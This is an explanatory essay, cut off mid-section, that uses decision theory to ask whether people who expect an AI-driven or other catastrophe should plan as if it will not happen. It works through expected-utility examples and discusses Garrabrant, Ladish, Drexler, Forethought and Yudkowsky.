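# Is It Rational to Plan as if Catastrophe Will Not Happen?

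## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

People who think a catastrophe is likely still have to make plans, and many of those plans can succeed only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Whether such planning is rational is a question in decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing what will happen. A catastrophe here means an event after which the planner can no longer achieve her aims, and the usual example is human extinction. Much of the recent debate comes from people worried about advanced AI, but someone who plants an orchard during a war faces the same problem.

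Nadia, a hypothetical thirty-five-year-old, thinks civilisation has a 40% chance of lasting another thirty years. She has to decide whether to put money into a pension or spend it now, and whether to join a project that would produce results in five years or a better one that would take twenty-five. She also has to decide whether to keep looking for a way to prevent the catastrophe, though every idea she has found so far will probably fail. If she assumes the catastrophe will not happen, she has no reason to keep looking, but if she treats it as certain, the pension is a waste of money.

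### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists break a problem like Nadia's into parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out with the case of a walker who may or may not take an umbrella. An act is something the planner can choose. A state is a way the world may turn out that lies outside her control. An outcome is what results from the two together, and its utility is a number for how strongly she prefers it. With invented utilities, Nadia's pension decision looks like this:

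| | Civilisation lasts thirty years (probability 0.4) | Catastrophe within thirty years (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Save** | Comfortable old age (utility 10) | Frugal years, money never used (utility 2) |
| **Spend** | Poor old age (utility 1) | Better years while they last (utility 4) |

The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its outcomes multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act, all added up:

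EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

Saving has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and spending has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. So Nadia should save, even though she thinks she will probably never use the money.

She would have reached the same answer by planning on survival, that is, by ranking her plans only by how well they do if no catastrophe occurs. In the left-hand column saving beats spending by 10 to 1. But the agreement depends on the numbers. Saving gains her 9 if civilisation lasts and costs her 2 if it does not, so it wins only while the chance of lasting is above 2/11, or about 18%. At 10% she should spend, and a planner who looked only at the left-hand column would go on saving. (The right-hand column drops out safely when every act does equally well in it.)

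The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella case, the chance of rain is 60%. Under one set of utilities, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. Under a second set, which ranks the outcomes in the same order, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Nadia therefore has to decide how much worse a poor old age would be, which is harder than deciding that it would be worse.

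Nadia's 40% probability applies to the value of an outcome, not to the amount she would need to live on in old age. The forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* suggests saving some percentage of what you would have saved in "normal worlds", though it adds that keeping the same confidence of not running out might take somewhat more. If Nadia used 40% as that percentage, she would have only two-fifths of the pension she needed in every future where she reached old age and needed a whole one.

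Decision theorists disagree about how to understand "the probability of an outcome given an act". Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability. For X given Y, this is P(X and Y) / P(Y), which keeps only the possibilities in which Y is true and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. They therefore count it in an act's favour if the act is a sign of good things. Causal decision theorists use the unconditional probability of each state and ask what the act would lead to in that state. The two methods agree when each state is just as probable whichever act the planner chooses and each act has a settled outcome in each state. Nadia's saving plausibly meets these conditions, since her pension contributions have no bearing on whether civilisation lasts. Her search for a way out may not, because its purpose is to change the odds. If it doesn't, "catastrophe"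 is not strictly a state, and she needs a finer description, such as "a workable remedy exists and she would find it if she looked".

Nadia's choice of project also depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) uses the term in this way for existential catastrophe. With a steady hazard rate of 3% a year, civilisation has about a 40% chance of lasting thirty years (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40), an 86% chance of reaching the five-year payoff and a 47% chance of reaching the one in twenty-five years. The later project therefore has to be worth about 1.8 times as much to break even, but if Nadia planned on survival, she would take it for any improvement at all. If all the danger fell within the next five years, both payoffs would have the same 40% chance and she would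 be right to take the better project. She cannot tell which case she is in from her single figure for thirty years.

### Believing, conditioning and setting aside

"Assume no catastrophe" can mean at least three things. It can mean believing that civilisation will last, but Nadia does not believe this. She can still make it a planning assumption, which is a claim she builds a plan on whether or not she believes it. Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for treating a claim as a premise in practical reasoning in this way.

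She might instead condition on survival, keeping only the possible futures without the catastrophe and rescaling their probabilities. Or she might set the catastrophe aside, imagining that it could not happen and leaving the rest of her model as it was. These last two are easy to confuse, and philosophers have studied the difference in work on supposition. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2021) illustrates it with the Kennedy assassination. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that somebody else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. Here we reason as if we had learned that the supposition is true. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed, reasoning as if a small miracle had made the supposition true.

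Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, give a numerical example of the same contrast. An office worker starts with a 0.5% credence that there is a fire in the building. If she supposes that the alarm goes off, as if she had learned it, her credence rises to 3.2%. If she supposes that something set the alarm off regardless of what had happened before, it stays at 0.5%. Her credence in an evacuation is 98% under either supposition. Both suppositions affect her credence in what the alarm causes, but only the first affects her credence in its possible causes.

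Nadia's case has the same structure. Say she thinks there is a 25% chance that governments will agree a treaty that reduces the danger, and that civilisation has a 70% chance of lasting with the treaty and 30% without it. Together these give her overall 40% chance of survival. Conditional on survival, the chance of the treaty is 0.175 / 0.4, or about 44%. If she sets the catastrophe aside, it stays at 25%. She should use 44% when deciding what kind of old age to save for, since she will draw the pension only if civilisation lasts. But she should use 25% when deciding whether to join a project that needs the treaty next year, because 44% would overstate the project's chance of getting it.

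### Two dates that compete

Conditioning on no catastrophe and setting catastrophe aside can also produce forecasts that differ by decades. In *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant complains about a question he often hears: by what date do you give a 50% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), conditional on civilisation not collapsing first? He thinks most people take this to mean they should ignore the possibility of collapse, which is more useful to discuss but is not what the question literally means.

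In his example, Alice thinks that if nuclear war were impossible, AGI would arrive at some point in the next 100 years, with every date equally likely. She thinks the same about an extinction-level nuclear war if AGI were impossible. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

Ignoring war, Alice's median date for AGI is year 50. Now condition on no war happening before AGI, and let x be the fraction of the century that has passed. The probability that war has not come by x is 1 − x, which is 0.9 at year 10 and 0.1 at year 90, so conditioning shifts probability toward early AGI dates. After rescaling, the chance that AGI has arrived by x is 1 − (1 − x)². This reaches one half at x ≈ 0.29, so the conditional median is about year 29. Garrabrant gives 33, which is the mean of the conditional distribution, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Alice's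 AGI date moves about twenty years earlier because she fears a war, even though nothing in her view makes AGI easier to build.

To get the answer he wants, Garrabrant proposes a different procedure. He draws a future at random and, if it ends in war, replaces it with another in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe has come before the time of that war. He repeats this until AGI comes first. This amounts to keeping Alice's hazard rate for AGI and removing the one for war, and as one commenter on the post observed, it gives back year 50. The same commenter doubted that the procedure means much if the two events share causes, such as the pace of technology or the state of politics. Another expected them to share causes, since military conflict raises the risk of nuclear war and gives governments a reason to push computing forward. That seems a fair worry, because Alice can set war aside cleanly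 only if her two dates are independent, as Garrabrant made them.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this, because patients with one disease can die of another. In their terms, the war in Alice's story is a competing event, which *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) defines as any event that makes it impossible for the event of interest to occur. Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, distinguish two answers to the question of what share of women will be diagnosed with breast cancer before age 75. One is the real-world share, which is lower because some women die of other causes first. The other is the share in a hypothetical world where nothing else could kill them before 75. They recommend the hypothetical figure for comparing populations and the real-world figure for planning health services.

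For Alice, the real-world chance that AGI has arrived by year 50 is 37.5%. With war set aside it is 50%, and conditional on no war first it is 75%. A planner who needs to know how likely she is to actually see AGI by then should use the 37.5%, and either of the other two can mislead her. Gorfine and Nevo (2026) go further in criticizing hypothetical figures like the 50%. They argue in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* that it often makes no scientific sense to imagine competing events gone, because the figure depends on an intervention that would prevent them, and there may be no such intervention. The same problem arises with war, since general disarmament and a century of good luck would both remove it but might lead to AGI arriving at quite different dates.

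Published forecasts include these assumptions too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The pooled forecast gave even odds by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but even odds only by 2116 that they could do the same for every occupation. The two events sound nearly the same, but only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues name this difference as one possible cause of the gap. The assumption would make the forecast for tasks earlier, but about seventy years is a lot for one clause to explain. The question about occupations also came after several questions on particular jobs, and the survey cannot separate the effect of those questions from the effect of the assumption.

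A conditional date can be misread even when it is stated clearly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, conditional on that happening, a median year of 2050. Someone with exactly those views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), not 50%. The date by which she would give it a 50% chance falls between 2050 and 2065, because the experts put the conditional chance by 2065 at 75%, which makes the overall chance 60%.

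Another commenter on Garrabrant's post found a stranger result. Suppose you expect the first human to set foot on another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but a disaster might delay it. With a one-in-two chance of a ten-year delay, the average date is year 55, and with the same chance of a hundred-year delay, it is year 100. But if the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the futures containing it drop out of the calculation and the average jumps back to year 50. The commenter acknowledged that a more realistic model would give a smoother curve, but it would still turn downwards eventually. Setting catastrophes aside causes the jump, because it excludes a danger only once it passes a threshold of severity. Anyone who plans on survival risks the same result, since she counts threats that would damage her plan but ignores those that would end everything.

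People who have thought about choices like Nadia's defend four main positions:

- Plan for the futures in which success is possible, because a choice that makes no difference in the doomed futures should depend on the others.
- Keep planning in the world you expect, bad odds included, because a plan built for a more hopeful world may do nothing in the real one.
- Discount the future by the chance that it never arrives, so that a benefit with a 40% chance of being there to enjoy counts for 40% of its value.
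- Give the worst outcomes extra weight, beyond what their probability alone would earn them.

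## Position one: plan for the futures in which success is possible

Nadia should save for her old age whether she counts every future or only those in which civilisation lasts. People who hold the first position think these two ways of planning agree often enough for planners to rely on it. They also think a planner should base her choices on the futures in which she can make a difference, because nothing she chooses will help in those where the catastrophe comes whatever she does.

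### When the catastrophe drops out

The expected utility of any act A splits into a survival part and a catastrophe part:

EU(A) = P(survival given A) × V(A, survival) + P(catastrophe given A) × V(A, catastrophe)

V(A, survival) is the expected value of the act across the futures with no catastrophe, and V(A, catastrophe) is its expected value across the rest. Now suppose the odds are fixed, so that the chance of survival is the same number s whichever act she chooses. Suppose also that the losses are equal, so that every act has the same value c if the catastrophe happens. For any two acts A and B, the term (1 − s) × c then appears in both sums and cancels:

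EU(A) − EU(B) = s × [V(A, survival) − V(B, survival)]

If s is above zero, the sign of this difference depends only on the bracket, so the best act given survival is also the best act overall. The value of s affects how much the choice matters, but not which act is best. Someone who gives survival a 1% chance should therefore make the same choice as someone who gives it 90%, without having to believe that survival is likely.

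Suppose a card player has 40 cards left in her deck and one more draw. One play wins if she draws any of four cards, and another wins if she draws either of two. In card games, a draw that would still let a losing player win is called an out, so the first play has four outs and the second has two. Even with the first play, she loses 90% of the time. But her choice doesn't change the order of the deck, and all losses are equally bad, so she can ignore every draw that loses either way and choose the play with four outs.

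She has to compare the plays over the same set of draws. If she judged each play only on the draws where that play wins, both would succeed every time. People easily make this mistake with real plans when they imagine a world in which a plan works and then judge the plan by how well it does there.

The result also holds only if all losses are equally bad. Suppose the tournament gives 100 points for a win, and the two-out play earns 10 points for a narrow defeat when it fails. That play is then worth 14.5 points on average (5% of 100 plus 95% of 10), against 10 for the other. Losses are also unequal in the case of Nadia's pension, which is why she should stop saving once the chance that civilisation lasts falls below about 18%.

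The probabilities in the survival part must be conditional on survival. A planner who sets the catastrophe aside and uses unconditional probabilities can rank plans wrongly, even when the odds are fixed and the losses equal. Nadia thought that governments had a 25% chance of agreeing a treaty, or 44% conditional on survival. Suppose one plan is worth 100 if civilisation lasts and there is a treaty, and nothing otherwise. Another is worth 35 if civilisation lasts, with or without a treaty, and nothing otherwise. The plan that needs the treaty has the higher expected utility, 17.5 against 14. Conditioning on survival gives the same order (44 against 35), but using the unconditional probability of a treaty reverses it (25 against 35).

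### Acts that change the odds

Fixed odds are a reasonable assumption for pensions and orchards. They are a poor one for anybody whose work is meant to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose a group can do nothing, or take on project X or project Y, and that a catastrophe is worth zero in every case:

| | Chance of survival | Value if the group survives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 50% | 100 | 50 |
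| **Project X** | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| **Project Y** | 70% | 100 | 70 |

A group that plans on survival picks X, because X is worth 120 if the group survives and Y is worth only 100. But Y has the higher expected utility, and still would if it raised the chance of survival to just above 60%. Planning on survival also makes Y look no better than doing nothing, which is also worth 100 if the group survives, so even a planner who began by worrying about the catastrophe would see no reason to try to prevent it.

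Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future, gives an exact way to separate the two kinds of benefit in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe under some baseline act, such as doing nothing, and K₀ the expected value of the future if no catastrophe occurs. Let P and K be the same quantities under the act in question. The gain over the baseline is then:

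(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀)

The first term is the act's "existential impact", which comes from changing the odds of survival. The second is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the surviving futures better. Project Y gains 20, all of it existential impact, and project X gains 10, all of it trajectory impact. Someone who plans on survival counts only the difference between K and K₀. A simple fix is for her to rank plans by how well they do given survival when they don't change the odds, and to use the full sum when they do.

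### Playing to one's outs

The card comparison has had a following among people who expect the worst from AI. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on risks from AI, proposed it in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks human extinction is very likely and had suggested that his colleagues aim to die with dignity. In Ladish's example, a player who is far behind in the trading card game Magic: The Gathering is tempted to limit her losses, but if she is far enough behind, this almost always fails. A good player works out which draws would let her win and plays as if one of them were coming, even though she knows she will probably lose.

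Ladish doesn't think this strategy differs from Yudkowsky's. His complaint is about motivation. The phrase "dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he would rather picture someone careful and still trying to win. (He says he is confident only that the new framing helps him and people like him.)

He also says that a planner shouldn't bet everything on one unlikely scheme just because it is the only one she has, and that if she knows of no outs, playing to her outs means looking for some. But he expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it legitimate to pick one of them and start work on it even if the others will probably fail. The proof supports this, because in futures where the other parts fail, her part makes no difference, so those futures give her no reason to prefer one way of doing it over another.

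Several commenters thought the comparison would mislead people, because a Magic player can work out her outs and nobody can do that for the world. A person may mistake something for an out, or ruin outs she hasn't noticed while pursuing the ones she has. Suppose a bold play wins on the four cards a player has spotted, while a patient play wins on only two of those but also on three cards whose use she has missed. She plays boldly because she counts four outs against two, but the patient play actually has five. One commenter pointed out that "the next few turns will be less devastating than I think" is often an out, and that it favours sound general play over a gamble on any particular card.

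This objection doesn't refute the theory, since the outs she missed are also futures in which success is possible. But it counts heavily against how people would apply the theory, and more so for a group than for a single player. Another commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership and expected their efforts to conflict. A third noted that a plan that does great damage is much easier to find than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could undo the good done by the rest. Ladish agreed that this concern was legitimate, though he thought people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

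Participants in the thread also offered a partial answer for people who have no outs. One knew of none but had some idea of what an out might require, and was working on that while hoping somebody else would find one. Another compared the situation to tidying up a codebase when you don't know where the bugs are.

### How much effort to spend

A planner who assumes survival may rank her plans correctly and still not know how hard to work for the best one. If one plan is 20 units better than another given survival, choosing it is worth 10 units when the chance of survival is 50%, but only 0.2 units when the chance is 1%. She should pick the better plan in both cases but give up far less for it in the second.

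Suppose our card player would win $60, and finishing the match takes an hour that she values at $5. With four outs in 40 cards, playing on is worth $6, so she should stay. If she had only the two-out play, playing on would be worth $3, so she should go home. She cannot decide whether to stay by counting outs alone, because that only compares ways of playing on. Both plays take the hour whether she wins or loses, so if she loses, she is $5 worse off than if she had left, whichever play she chose.

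A commenter on Ladish's post made the same point about drastic action. A drastic measure might be worth a lot of pain if it improves humanity's chances by 2%, but perhaps not if it improves them by only 0.02%, given everything else people care about. Someone who only plays to her best out would take it in both cases. Ladish had already said that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, but the commenter thought this answered the wrong question. When every available plan has a tiny chance, the one with the highest chance might still be drastic, and the planner then has to ask whether that chance is high enough to justify the pain.

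### Where the value lies

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a related argument to reach a fairly hopeful estimate in an interview with the research group AI Impacts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the interview in his *Alignment Newsletter*. Christiano argued that few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if many did, there would be no expected value left. A hundred such dangers, for example, would leave 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the value, or about one part in 38,000. He concluded that one should start out doubting that any particular danger is that large.

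This argument is incomplete, because there may really be a hundred such dangers and the future may be nearly worthless. The discussion that followed produced a fuller version. Suppose you don't know whether you live in a fragile world, with a hundred dangers that each destroy a tenth of what remains, or a robust world with none of them. If you give each a 50% chance, the robust world holds 99.997% of the expected value. If you give the robust world only a 1% chance, it still holds 99.7%. Unless you are almost certain that the world is fragile, nearly all the expected value is in the robust world, so it would be strange to base a decision on the fragile one.

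One reader replied with the example of a person falling from a 90-storey building. Most of her expected utility lies in the worlds where somebody has put up a net, but she will almost certainly hit the ground. The reader thought the decision theory looked right but found it "a lot less comforting than the interview made it sound". This seems correct, because in the two-world example the robust world has 99.997% of the value but only a 50% chance of being real, and anyone estimating how likely things are to go well needs the 50%.

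Christiano's estimate doesn't depend entirely on this argument. According to Shah, he thinks AI reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, partly because the case for doom would fail if any one of several things were true: the problem doesn't exist, a little effort solves it, or people agree not to build the dangerous systems. He also thinks a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5%. A pessimist can dispute these claims about probability without disputing the argument about value.

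The value a future holds also differs from the value a planner can add to it. If the robust world will be fine whatever she does, her work adds nothing there. The falling woman's choices matter if the net is a few metres to one side, but not if it is directly beneath her.

Solving one danger can also look worthless when others remain. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each guarantee a catastrophe. Only fixing all three would then avert catastrophe. The commenter compared this with the O-ring theory in economics, in which several tasks must all go well for any of them to be worth much.

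In a milder version, each of three dangers independently has a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, so the chance of survival is 0.1%. Removing one danger raises that to 1%. If other people have already removed the other two, the same work raises the chance of survival from 10% to 100%, a gain a hundred times as large. A group that specialises in pandemics should therefore choose its methods largely for the futures in which the other groups succeed, though its funders still need to know how likely those futures are.

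### Assuming that the other problems get solved

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the boldest use of this reasoning. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* he argues that the world is on a path to superintelligent AI, and that nothing else will matter if people cannot steer the AI. He concludes that strategists should assume people can steer it, because planning is useless in futures where they cannot. Strategists may then also count on its help with other problems that look intractable today.

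Drexler distinguishes spectators, who reason forward from the present and estimate the odds, from participants, who start from what success would look like and work backward to what it would require. For example, reliably secure software would more or less require formally verified systems (those with a mathematical proof that they do what they should), and producing those at scale would require AI that can do the verification. He calls this method "conditional analysis" in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

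He also gives it as a formula. Where X, Y and Z are three problems that people must solve in order to succeed, he writes:

P(solve X) = P(solve X | solve Y, solve Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Read literally, the formula makes the chance of solving X the same whether or not anyone solves Y and Z. That is nearly the opposite of his point, since he wants to allow for one solution helping with another. He restricts the formula to "the possible worlds we're considering", the ones with overall success. But in those worlds people have solved X, so both sides equal one and the formula holds for every problem, however hard.

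What he needs is something slightly different. The chance of complete success under an act A is:

P(X, Y and Z given A) = P(Y and Z given A) × P(X given Y, Z and A)

If anything short of complete success is worthless, and A doesn't change the chance of solving Y and Z, then the best way to tackle X is the one most likely to work in futures where others have solved Y and Z. The proof is the same as the one for fixed odds and equal losses, with "Y and Z are not both solved" replacing the catastrophe.

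Suppose there is a 10% chance that others will solve Y and Z. A dependent approach to X uses the tools that their solutions would provide, and works 60% of the time with those tools and 5% without them. A self-sufficient approach works 30% of the time either way. The self-sufficient approach is much more likely to solve X (30% against 10.5%), but the dependent one is twice as likely to lead to complete success (6% against 3%). Drexler's participant would rightly choose the dependent approach, and a spectator predicting whether it will solve X would rightly give it a 10.5% chance. The 60% should not be quoted as a forecast, because it assumes that others solve Y and Z.

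The result can reverse if the approach to X affects the chance of solving Y and Z. Suppose a cooperative approach to X works only 40% of the time given solutions to Y and Z, but also raises the chance of those solutions from 10% to 20%. It leads to complete success 8% of the time, more often than either of the other approaches, but a planner who took solutions to Y and Z for granted would reject it.

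Drexler's larger assumption is that only futures with steerable superintelligence matter. *AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply by a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, questions this. The group wants an international treaty to halt the race to build more capable systems until researchers know how to build them safely, and the reply suggests that such a treaty may be the neglected route to success. If it is, then in some futures worth planning for, nobody will have a superintelligence to help for years at least, and anyone who counted on that help will be badly prepared.

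The reply also calls the division between spectators and participants a false dichotomy, because engineers need scientists' predictions to choose what to build. That seems right, and it applies to Drexler himself, since "Steerable superintelligence or nothing else matters" is a prediction about which routes to success are closed.

He has reasons to expect superintelligence to be steerable. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he points out that human institutions already manage huge projects by dividing up planning, decision, execution and review, without any one person controlling the whole. AI systems could fill the same roles with limited tasks and budgets, while rival systems check each other's work. If he is right, futures with steerable superintelligence are more likely than pessimists think. But these reasons don't show that every other route fails, which his assumption also requires.

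### Survival as evidence

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026) probably gives the most careful version of the first position. The post's writer, whose best guess is that an AI race ends in disaster, treats many long-term projects as hedges, meaning bets that are worthwhile if the main expectation is wrong. These projects include two avocado trees, grown from pits in 2023 and recently moved to the garden. An avocado tree normally takes about ten years to bear fruit.

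The post's financial example is more surprising. The author and their spouse sold their shares in the AI company OpenAI, partly because of their beliefs about the company but mostly because of survival-weighting. The author reasons that if they are still alive to enjoy the money in 2040, OpenAI shares will probably have become worthless for one reason or another, so it made sense to sell in 2025.

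Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI boom that quadruples the share price but leaves the shares' owners a 20% chance of survival. Without the boom, the shares become worthless and the owners have a 90% chance of survival. On average, the share price doubles. But in the futures where the owners survive, the chance that the boom happened is only 18% (0.1 out of 0.55), and the shares are worth on average 73% of today's price. If money matters to the owners only in those futures, they should sell, even though they expect the price to double.

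The author has not stopped trying to change the odds and mentions joining a protest against the AI race. The overall chance of survival also affects how much the author invests in the future at all. "I've been playing a lot of video games", the post adds. A comment under it explains the connection by comparing a benefit that comes later to cleaning up a park, which does more good if the park will have more visitors. So the survival-weighted planner uses conditional reasoning to choose among plans that leave the odds alone, and unconditional reasoning for the rest. (Retirement saving raises more questions of this kind, and belongs with discounting.)

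*Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) considers a much longer shot: engineering the human germline, the DNA that parents pass on. The post presents this as probably the best way to greatly increase human intelligence, and greater intelligence as one of the best ways to reduce the danger from AGI. Children take a long time to grow up, and many people expect AGI within a decade or two, so the plan may come too late. But a one-in-three chance of having enough time only divides the plan's value by three. That would make it worse than an alternative half as good as the undiscounted plan, but still far better than one a hundredth as good. Timing alone is therefore not enough reason to reject the plan without comparing it with an alternative.

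### Which world gets saved

In the share example, owners who are alive in 2040 can infer something about what happened to AI. The economist Philip Trammell noticed in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) that preventing a catastrophe is informative in the same way. An effort can prevent a disaster only in a world where the disaster would otherwise have happened, and such a world may be worse than average in other respects.

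In Trammell's example, human psychology may allow people to become steadily more peaceful until war disappears, or some rage may always remain and cause wars and mass torture from time to time. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, but a civilisation-ending war is more likely in the violent kind. Preventing asteroid impacts therefore saves worlds that are, on average, no more violent than others, while preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves violent ones. If the future would be good in the peaceful case and very bad in the violent one, a planner might support preventing asteroid impacts and oppose preventing nuclear war. A more moderate planner might think both worthwhile but spend more of her time on asteroids.

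Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) illustrates the idea with a numerical example. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future that is 19% as good as the best feasible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is 1% as good. The average quality of the future is then 10%. Suppose we then learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe. The chance that the world is badly run rises to 95% (0.38 out of 0.40), and the expected quality of the future we saved falls to 1.9%. On these figures, raising the chance of survival is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would suggest.

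Conditioning on survival in the ordinary way makes the error worse. Badly run worlds are less likely to survive, so the worlds that survive without help have an average quality of about 12%. A planner who used that figure as the value of each extra world she saved would overestimate that value more than sixfold.

It is less clear how far anyone can apply this. Commenters on Trammell's post pointed out that nuclear war could start by accident, which would be little evidence of human violence, and that people's behaviour changes with culture and circumstances. Trammell granted that the difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids might be small, and that the point about culture and circumstances was a good argument against putting much weight on the example. He still held that the value of a future can depend on what it was saved from. One reviewer often used the reasoning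 to set priorities but was unsure whether it had ever led to a useful conclusion.

The worlds at greatest risk from AI might also be unusually valuable if they survive. Forethought gives the example of algorithms that could get far more out of each unit of computing than today's. These would make an AI takeover more likely, but would also let a surviving civilisation produce more value. On balance, Forethought thinks the opposite correlation is stronger, with riskier worlds tending to be less valuable even if they survive, but it calls the question debatable.

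### Making survival worth more

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk, proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential as such a catastrophe, even if it doesn't kill everyone. A follower of Maxipok considers only existential impact. This is the reverse of the mistake in the choice between projects X and Y, where planning on survival meant considering only trajectory impact.

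*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates a drawback of Maxipok with a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone using advanced bioweapons. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, and reduce the value of the future by 5% at all later times. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 100, forming it lowers expected value from 99 to 95. The existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, but following Maxipok would still mean forming the government.

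A defender of Maxipok could reply that realistic futures are either very good or nearly worthless, and that nothing people do now will produce anything in between. Trajectory impact would then hardly exist. Forethought considers three reasons to think futures divide this way. Surviving societies might all converge on a nearly ideal form. Value might have a ceiling that most decent futures would come close to. Or the best uses of resources might be so much better than the others that only futures devoted to them would have significant value.

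Forethought objects to convergence by imagining a dictator with permanent power who learns what is good and doesn't care. It also argues that the ceiling on how good a future can be has no matching limit on how bad one can be, so some bad futures could still be far worse than others. I think its best objection concerns the division of resources.

That objection requires only that more than one group controls the future's resources. If some groups put their share to the best use and others don't, the future's value could fall anywhere between almost nothing and almost the maximum, and people alive now might affect the size of those shares. Forethought also answers the worry that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. It argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that the first division of space among rival groups could be permanent. It considers such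 a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction.

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses this idea to argue for working on how good the future will be if humanity survives. His model approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The approximation holds if catastrophe leaves almost nothing of value, nearly all the value lies far ahead, and nobody today can change the chance of surviving later centuries.

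MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for S, the chance that we survive, and 10% for F, the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

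These figures measure the size of the two problems, but not how much of either anyone can solve. MacAskill regards this uncertainty as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. Forethought guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. It also concedes that a new field might take years to produce anything useful, and that superintelligence might arrive first.

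The size comparison also depends on being fairly hopeful about survival. Perfecting the future adds S × (1 − F) and removing the risk adds F × (1 − S), so perfecting the future adds more exactly when S is greater than F. With Nadia's 40% chance of survival and the same 10% for F, it adds six times as much as removing the risk. For someone who gives survival a 5% chance, it adds about half as much.

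## Position two: keep planning in the world you expect

A planner who concentrates on the futures in which she can succeed still has to identify them, and people under pressure often pick the one in which their own plan works. They argue that if this assumption is false we are doomed anyway, so we may as well assume it is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose advice to die with dignity prompted Ladish's card comparison, attacked this reasoning in an April 2022 post. He thinks people should keep planning in the world they expect, however bad the odds, and that a proper expected utility calculation supports this.

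### What was a joke and what was not

Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April, so readers had to work out how much of it he meant. Its title announced "death with dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" A colleague at MIRI later explained in a comment that only the title and that answer were jokes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, both endorsed the comment.

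The rest of the post gave Yudkowsky's real views in loose language. He wrote of doubling humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", but according to the comment he didn't mean the zeros literally. MIRI had not given up, and its staff were not all as gloomy as he was. When the colleague surveyed its researchers a year earlier, five replied, with estimates of the chance of failure ranging from 66% to 98%. Yudkowsky defines a project's "dignity" as how much it improves the odds of survival, rather than as quiet acceptance of death, and he measures it on a scale that can still register progress when the odds are tiny.

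Another imaginary reader in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work. Yudkowsky tells him that someone who conditions on a falsehood has stepped out of reality. The reader replies that all of humanity's expected utility lies in the worlds where his scheme is feasible. Yudkowsky responds with four arguments, some of which prove much more than others.

### One favourable state is not all the winnable states

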